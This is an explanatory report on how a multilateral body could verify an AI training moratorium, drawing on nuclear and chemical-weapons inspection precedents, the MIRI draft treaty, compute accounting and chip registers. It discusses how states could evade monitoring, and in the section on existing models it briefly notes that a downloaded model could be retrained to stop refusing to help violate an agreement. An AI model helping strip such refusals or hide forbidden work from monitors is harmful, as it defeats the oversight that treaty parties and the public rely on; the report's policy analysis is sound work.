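# Investigating violations of an AI treaty: the evidence-gathering powers and limits of a multilateral body

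## Treaty monitoring bodies and what an AI moratorium would ask of them

An AI moratorium is a binding halt or cap on AI development above a stated level, such as a limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model. No existing treaty imposes one. If states ever conclude such a treaty, each will want to know whether the others are complying, and they will need a body to find out.

A state that has joined the treaty (a "party") may suspect another of secretly training a forbidden model. It might have satellite pictures of a building with more power lines than a warehouse needs, or the word of an engineer who has left the country. The treaty has to settle in advance who employs the inspectors, which buildings they may enter, what they may copy, and who decides what their evidence shows. Without such rules, the treaty's limits have little force. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the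 Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states that cannot check on each other have reason to assume the worst and cheat in turn. Governments have already worked through these questions for nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and their experience provides most of the evidence on how a body for AI might work.

### Who gathers evidence, who judges and who enforces

Treaty bodies usually separate investigation from judgment and leave enforcement to states. The secretariat, the permanent staff including inspectors, gathers and assesses evidence. A political organ, a council or board of member states, judges whether a party has broken its obligations. States can then act alone or through the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member.

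Under Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can also withdraw its technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

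Governments accept inspectors more readily when the inspectors cannot declare them in violation, and a council's finding has the backing of the states that voted for it. But a well-documented case can stall at the council or at a later stage.

Four institutions recur in any discussion of how to check an AI treaty:

- The **IAEA**, founded in 1957, runs safeguards, the system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, by the count of Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*
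- The **Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)**, in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Unlike the nuclear agency, it polices a complete ban on a class of weapon.
- The **test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO)** listens for nuclear explosions with a network of 337 facilities, among them seismic stations and detectors of radioactive particles. Its treaty dates from 1996 but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have held back. Until they ratify, the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. It passes its data to governments, which draw their own conclusions.
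- **UN sanctions panels** are small teams of experts who report to a committee of the Security Council on breaches of sanctions. They have no right to enter anyone's territory, and work from documents, interviews and whatever governments choose to share. A panel also lapses unless the Council renews it: a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the one that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### Three models of inspector

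Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared how states have staffed inspections. Their analysis grew out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and draws on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish three models.

In party-on-party inspection, states inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Agreement-established inspectors work for an organisation that the treaty creates, such as the OPCW. Delegated inspectors come from an organisation that already exists. The IAEA, for example, was eleven years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 assigned it to check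 that states without nuclear weapons did not build them.

The choice of inspector correlates closely with the number of parties. Bilateral treaties in the dataset use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors, whether new or delegated, 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties the institutional share rises to 47.4%. This is partly because mutual inspection becomes harder to manage as parties are added. Two states that inspect each other have two inspecting relationships, while 190 states would have almost 36,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a state under investigation finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

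These percentages show what states agreed to, not which measures detected cheating. Slightly less than half of the multilateral cases include institutional inspectors, so the precedent for them is strong but not universal.

In the data, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors that send data back to them, at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties inspecting each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing) come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A multilateral AI treaty that protected such surveillance would therefore have no precedent in the data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a purpose-built inspectorate, which is one of several rival designs.

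### What the inspectors would be looking for

A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium. An AI inspector would have to establish what a set of computers has calculated, which takes some explaining.

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computing process that produces or changes these weights. The computers repeatedly try the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Pre-training builds a general model from huge datasets, while post-training refines an existing model. Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

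The usual measure of a training run's size is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of such operations in parallel. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which manages about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with that capacity. The total for a run is then, roughly:

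total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they ran can calculate the most training that could have taken place there. The inspector cannot tell from this whether any training did take place, because the same chips are also used for inference. This is why there is interest in chip-use verification, a general term for methods of telling what kind of work chips are doing.

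Andersson Sundén and colleagues regard this as the first of three places where the comparison with arms control fails. They point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous as well as whether an item is present. But sarin is an extreme case. Enriched uranium is used in both power stations and bombs, and nuclear inspectors deal with this by measuring its quantity and enrichment. A cap set in FLOP would give AI inspectors a similar number to measure and spare them some of the harder judgements about what a model can do.

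Their other two worries, pay and speed, are harder to resolve. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the industry most wants to hire the people best able to recognise a disguised training run. The OPCW makes its shortage worse by limiting staff to seven years' service. The chemical convention's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months, so the rules for inspecting them would need almost constant revision.

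### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for an AI moratorium comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary.

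The draft treaty lets parties run training of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Above that level, they must report the run before it starts, hand over the code and data for supervised review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. It counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic.

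Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The draft would let those models stay in use but ban anyone from training another on that scale.

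Parties must also move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The formula above shows how this limit on hardware supports the limits on training. If chips run at half their peak speed, clusters of different sizes reach the thresholds in these times:

| Threshold | What the draft forbids or requires above it | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
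|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 15 days | 6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 5 months | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 23 days | 2 days |

Scher and colleagues argue that the 16-chip limit would make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be practical. That seems right for the 10^24 ban but is less convincing for post-training, where a violator with a single legal, unmonitored cluster could pass the limit in five months. The right-hand column matters more for an investigator, because a state that had hidden 10,000 chips, worth roughly $300 million at the same prices, could finish a forbidden run in a little over two days. Inspectors would normally arrive afterwards and have to reconstruct what had happened.

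The thresholds would also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The draft therefore restricts some research into AI methods as well as training. Inspectors would have to check for restricted research too, although research can leave far fewer physical traces than a data centre.

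The draft's institutions follow the familiar division of labour. The Coalition Technical Body is the secretariat, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and consolidating information. In an emergency, its Director-General can immediately tighten a threshold for up to thirty days. The Executive Council is the political organ. Its only members at first are the United States and China, but it may admit others. It sets the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites that one party may request against another. MIRI explains that a party has five days to respond to an inquiry about its conduct. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that states take protective action. Enforcement is left to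 states, and as a last resort the draft allows them to launch targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility that is developing superintelligence.

The IAEA's Board has 35 members and can outvote an accused state, but the Council acts only by consensus. While the Council has two members, either can block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The procedure could work well against a third country, but it offers the United States and China little protection against each other. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely on their own intelligence services for that.

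### The politics in December 2026

Governments and experts disagree about whether a moratorium is desirable. Scher and colleagues accept that the one they propose would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think the danger of extinction outweighs all this. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent US ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The Trump administration rejects both a pause and new global institutions. The rest of this section considers only how anyone could check compliance with a moratorium.

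Interest in that question has grown quickly within the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they do not call for a halt. They argue that no company or country will slow down alone and that the tools do not yet exist.

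At the UN in September, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts both events for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Amodei wanted governments to work out how to verify what models can do. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

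Other permanent members of the Council also disagreed. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards, while Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should set its own controls. A treaty body with rights of entry would be hard to reconcile with the Russian position. Russia and the United States could each veto any attempt to enforce a moratorium through the Council.

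Britain has since proposed a more modest agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The third comes closest to verification, but it concerns companies. The proposal neither caps training nor gives one state the right to inspect another.

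The United States and China, which would fill MIRI's Executive Council, are meanwhile discussing AI with each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a September meeting as their first AI dialogue. Days later, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

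## Declarations and routine monitoring of declared sites

Inspectors can only notice that something is missing if they know what should be there. Treaty bodies therefore start from a declaration, a party's own formal account of the sites, materials or activities the treaty covers, and keep comparing it with what inspectors find. Nuclear inspectors have used this method, which is essentially bookkeeping, for more than fifty years.

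### Nuclear accountancy

States that have renounced nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements based on a common model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under this model, inspectors must promptly detect whether a significant quantity of nuclear material has left peaceful use, and the risk of early detection is meant to deter governments from diverting it. Inspectors rely mainly on accounting for the material, supported by seals and cameras.

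A state first divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", zones in which operators can measure whatever enters and leaves. It describes the layout of each plant to the agency, whose inspectors may visit to check the description. The state sends an initial report on all the nuclear material covered within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Operators then record every batch that arrives or leaves and keep the records for at least five years, and the state reports the changes monthly. Operators also periodically measure everything in the area, and the state submits this "physical inventory" within 30 days.

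Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material itself. They usually check a random selection of items from the inventory list by weighing them, measuring their radiation or sending samples to a laboratory. A practice guide from the IAEA (2014) describes a version of this system for factories that make reactor fuel. The operator declares arrivals and planned shipments through a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day, and holds each item for one to three working days in case inspectors come. Inspectors typically give less than 48 hours' notice. Because the operator cannot predict the visits, every day's declaration has to be accurate.

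Seals and cameras monitor sites between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and electronic seals log each opening. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors resolve the anomaly by measuring the material again, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

At the end of each accounting period, they calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

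MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the beginning physical inventory, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the ending physical inventory. The part in brackets is the amount that should be present according to the records. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero. For powders and liquids it almost never is, because every measurement has some error.

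The amount of error inspectors can tolerate depends on how much material a bomb needs. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 100 kg, takes in 800 kg and ships out 780 kg. According to the books, 120 kg should remain, but the operators measure 117 kg, so the MUF is 3 kg. The glossary puts the expected uncertainty for such plants at 1%, which on 800 kg is a standard deviation of 8 kg, so a 3 kg gap is well within measurement error. But 8 kg is also a significant quantity. If inspectors relied on accountancy alone and set their alarm so that an honest plant would trigger it one year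 in twenty, a state that removed 8 kg would have about a three-in-four chance of going undetected. The chance of detection would reach 95% only if the state took roughly 26 kg. The agency calls hiding a removal this way "diversion into MUF", and large plants need seals and cameras as well as accurate measurements to guard against it.

### Chip registers and permission to train

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them, and many have serial numbers. A data centre's records should match the count exactly, and someone has to explain each missing chip.

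Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and register it. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips, even within one country, must give the technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval, and inspectors may watch the move.

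Connections are on the list because the draft defines a cluster partly by them. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job. Without this rule, an owner could avoid registering a supercomputer by splitting it between several buildings.

Operators of declared AI sites could try to deceive inspectors in much the same ways as nuclear operators. A nuclear operator can exaggerate how much material it has discarded, borrow some from another plant for an inspection, or leave a dummy in place of the real item. The draft deals with false discards by counting broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Serial numbers make borrowing harder. To catch dummies, inspectors would probably have to run a test calculation on a random selection of chips.

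The register's main weakness is that each state compiles its own. Inspectors can independently check the count of new chips, because the draft also places them in chip factories, where they can compare the number leaving with the number that later appears in the registers. There are few such factories, and Scher and colleagues note that one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. For chips sold before the treaty, inspectors would depend on sales records and the state's own search, and on satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers to reveal what the state left out.

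Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors on site. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

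This goes well beyond nuclear accountancy, in which states report what they do and inspectors check the report. It also gives two governments a veto over everyone else's medium-sized models. A university in Brazil would need written approval from both to train one, unless the technical body had granted an exception for its field, as the draft allows for medicine and self-driving cars. Inspectors would learn a great deal about declared research, but other countries may find the arrangement hard to accept.

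### Accounting for what the chips compute

The treaty limits what chips may compute, so knowing where they are is not enough. Computation is closer to plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which has to be measured, than to items that can be counted. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. The draft's ban on training begins at 10^24 operations, or 0.6% of that total, and its ban on post-training begins at 0.06%. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the centre's work, the remaining 1% would be enough for a forbidden training run.

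*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the general approach "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation. The paper describes three main ways to confirm the entries.

**Limiting network bandwidth.** When many chips train one model, each calculates corrections to the model's weights from its share of the data, and the chips then exchange them. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes, and a long run may exchange thousands of sets. A chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. If inspectors limit the connection between a group of chips and the outside to 10 megabytes a second, answers still get through easily,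 but one set of corrections takes more than five hours to send.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They think this setup needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, which makes the setup attractive for sensitive sites.

The MIRI draft's limits are so low, however, that a group of this size could break them without any outside connection. At 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second each, 128 chips would exceed the post-training limit in nine days and the limit on all training in three months. Inspectors would have to either make the groups much smaller, which would rule out running the largest models, or monitor activity inside each group some other way. Developers are also learning to train over slower links, which further weakens the limit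 on outside connections.

A verifier might be able to distinguish training and inference from the outside, because different kinds of work produce different patterns of power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to disguise its work. It would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the patterns each kind of job produces on that hardware. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, is harder to recognise as training because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which is inference, before the developer's software adjusts the weights.

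**Recomputing logged snapshots.** The equipment saves snapshots of the chips' memory at intervals. A verifier picks one, runs the declared code on the declared data from that point, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. It should not match if the chips were doing something else.

The verifier needs to recompute only a random sample of the logged work. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip centre has falsified 0.6% of the log to hide a run of 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who recomputes about 470 randomly chosen chip-hours, out of nearly 90 million in the year, has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. For the same chance of catching a post-training run at the 10^23 limit, the verifier would need to recompute about 4,700. Random sampling of nuclear fuel works the same way, and it makes the narrow margins look much less hopeless.

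The calculation assumes that recomputing a false entry always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee. Identical programs can produce slightly different results on different runs, so the verifier has to allow some mismatch, which a clever operator can exploit. An operator might also design code and data to pass the test. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the rechecking, and Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

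### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how such methods could reinforce each other. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, it identifies six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

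They argue that any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. This claim is about designs, because many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker. The table combines their assessment of what is missing with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Only the state's consent |
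| Bandwidth limits | Whether groups of chips could join in a large run | Minor changes to equipment, and an answer to training over slow links |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Suitable taps and analysis software |
| Power meters with recomputation | Whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to the total | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted computers and tests for faked code |
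| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, from its own records | Trustworthy designs that manufacturers adopt, and perhaps new chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any kind of violation | Little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could probably circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more hopeful about one device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025 on security mechanisms built into the chips, and thought two to five more years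 was a reasonable estimate.

A treaty concluded soon would therefore rely on inspectors in the buildings, slow cables and people willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Under a crude fallback in the MIRI draft, if the technical body cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This requires no new technology, and because owners would lose a lot of money while their chips were off, they would have a strong reason to help improve verification.

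### Small clusters

These methods cover only declared chips, and clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside the register. Running 16-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, as assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. At 8-bit precision, the times fall to 7.3 days and two years, because an H100's peak speed doubles and the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

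Two years is a reasonable obstacle for one cluster. But a state could combine several, each of which looks legal by itself:

| Separate 16-chip clusters | Cost of chips (2025) | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 10 | $5 million | 18 hours | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | $50 million | 2 hours | 18 hours | 7 days |

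These are best cases for the violator, because clusters that cooperate over ordinary internet connections lose much of their speed. Even if they lost 90% of it, 100 clusters would finish a run of 10^24 in ten weeks. The draft forbids such cooperation, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so the layers do not address this problem.

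Under nuclear safeguards, a state may ask the agency to exempt some material from inspection, but exemptions for plutonium and enriched uranium may not exceed one kilogram in total across the whole country, far less than a bomb requires. The MIRI draft instead applies its allowance to each cluster separately and sets no national ceiling. It requires states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale but decided against it because they expect few chips to be left over once states have registered the large clusters. A national ceiling on unregistered chips would be a modest addition and would at least give inspectors a limit to check against.

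### Military data centres

Armed forces use AI chips too, and no government will readily let foreign inspectors study what its military computes. The nuclear model agreement sets an awkward precedent by letting a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. The state must promise not to make weapons from the material, agree with the agency on when safeguards will resume, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets.

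An exemption like the one for submarine reactor fuel would do more damage in an AI treaty. If the fuel comes back under inspection, inspectors can at least measure how much is left. But chips look the same after a year of weather forecasting as after a forbidden training run, and a large cluster can complete such a run in days.

The MIRI draft contains no such exemption. It allows the technical body to adapt its methods to sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Unfortunately, automated monitoring is the least mature technology, and this approach would rely on it most at the sites where a state would have most to hide. Bandwidth limits may be the best available compromise, since they reveal almost nothing about the work. A government that rejected even those could still agree to keep the chips switched off under seal, although it would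 then have little obvious reason to want them.

### Existing models used for forbidden research

A capable model that stays in use under the draft could do some of the AI research it restricts. A verifier monitoring the chips would see what looks like permitted inference whether the model was designing a new training method or writing legal letters.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than what an existing one is working on. They accepted the risk because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. Later evidence weakens that judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that abilities relevant to AI research are growing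 fast and becoming harder to measure.

One remedy is to keep a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitor everything the model does there. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising, but it works only if no copy exists elsewhere, and developers have already published the weights of many models for anyone to download. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers could build models that refuse to help violate an international agreement. They considered this probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Someone with a downloaded copy could also try to train the model to stop refusing. For now, inspectors would have to look for forbidden research mainly through the people involved.

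### Better training methods and fixed limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so a limit on FLOP serves as a substitute. It becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, at which point the treaty would cover computers in ordinary offices.

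Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven on its own. The technical body would have to notice such a jump in time to lower the thresholds.

Recent data suggest that the body might have to act quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

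A FLOP limit would stop developers from reducing loss by using more computation, but not by using computation better. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the curve steepened because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained on a larger scale. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up and may not last, though some of the gain still came from better methods. The figures also come from one company and one test set, drawn from its own code, so they are a warning but not a basis for writing a new rate into a treaty.

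Pachocki proposes to use loss itself for "common limits", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A limit on loss would capture better methods as well as more computation. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a model could stay within the limit and still gain dangerous skills afterwards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that companies divide text into units of different sizes, so their figures for loss per unit are not comparable. Measuring loss per character would largely solve that problem.

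For inspectors, a limit on loss would work best alongside a FLOP limit. Under a FLOP limit, a developer knows before the run what is forbidden, whereas loss becomes known only during training. The MIRI draft already gives the technical body access to checkpoints of monitored runs, so inspectors could test these on text the developer has never seen and stop a run whose loss fell below an agreed level. They could not do this for an undeclared run.

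## Signs of undeclared activity: satellites, state intelligence and whistleblowers

Inspectors use a state's declaration to decide where to look, so a state that means to cheat will leave the forbidden site out. To find that site, a treaty body needs information from another source and the legal right to act on it, and nuclear inspectors have had trouble with both.

### The right to look for what a state left out

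A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out. A government could account for every gram of uranium at its power stations and still run a secret enrichment plant. For the first twenty years of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors checked declared material at declared plants and did not search for undeclared sites. They began to do so after a secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered in Iraq in 1991.

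The IAEA maintains that its standard agreements have always given it the right to check that states' declarations are complete. Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the agency's legal office, defends this reading in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The model agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it. During the negotiations in 1970 and 1971, the committee rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to reported material. The Board later acted on the broader reading when it asked the agency in 1991 to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. It affirmed the right in general terms in 1992 and applied the same reading to North Korea in 1993.

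Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argued the opposite in a 2012 Arms Control Law post about Iran, *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*. The article that grants the agency its rights requires inspectors to exercise them "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and in Joyner's view the rest of the agreement describes only how to check material that the state has reported. He also asks why governments would have written the 1997 Additional Protocol, which was meant to give inspectors more information and wider access, if inspectors could already search for secret activities.

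The post also disputes the agency's evidence. In a footnote to its reports on Iran, the agency claimed that the Board had confirmed the broad reading many times, and cited a meeting of March 1995. Joyner found in the record a statement by the chairman that several members criticised and the Board never voted on. On this view, Iran had complied with its safeguards agreement because inspectors could account for everything it had declared, and the agency broke the law by demanding more.

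Rockwood answers most of this. The standard agreement gives the agency the right to check completeness but few tools for doing so, and the Additional Protocol supplies them. The Board often decides through a chairman's summary, and did so when it found Iraq and Romania in non-compliance. Barry Kellman, another law professor, replied under Joyner's post that the UN Security Council had in any case ordered Iran in 2006 to take the steps the agency required. Joyner had argued that the Council could not enlarge the agency's powers in this way.

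The drafting history favours Rockwood, because the negotiators considered Joyner's limit and rejected it. But Joyner is right that the 1995 record is weak support. A safeguards agreement also has two parties, and neither can settle its meaning alone. Russia and several other states challenged the agency's approach again in 2012, four decades after the negotiators finished. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that inspectors may look for undeclared chips. The MIRI draft comes close, because it lists concealed chips and undeclared data centres among the violations that informants may report.

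Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceded in 1995 that no inspector can prove that a country contains no secret site, even with a clear right to search. But he also compared inspectors who keep to declared sites to someone who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

### Where leads come from

The test-ban organisation has the most independent source of leads because it runs its own sensor network. The network is designed to have 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that filter the air for radioactive particles, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. When several seismic stations record the same shock, analysts can calculate its origin and strength, and the wave pattern usually distinguishes an explosion from an earthquake. Only radioactive material proves that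 the explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, seismic stations registered the shock within minutes, and a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks later. All member states receive the same data, so none has to rely on another state's account.

No one could build such a network for AI, because a training run produces no signal in the ground or air that a sensor in another country could detect. An AI body would have to rely on the same kinds of sources as the IAEA.

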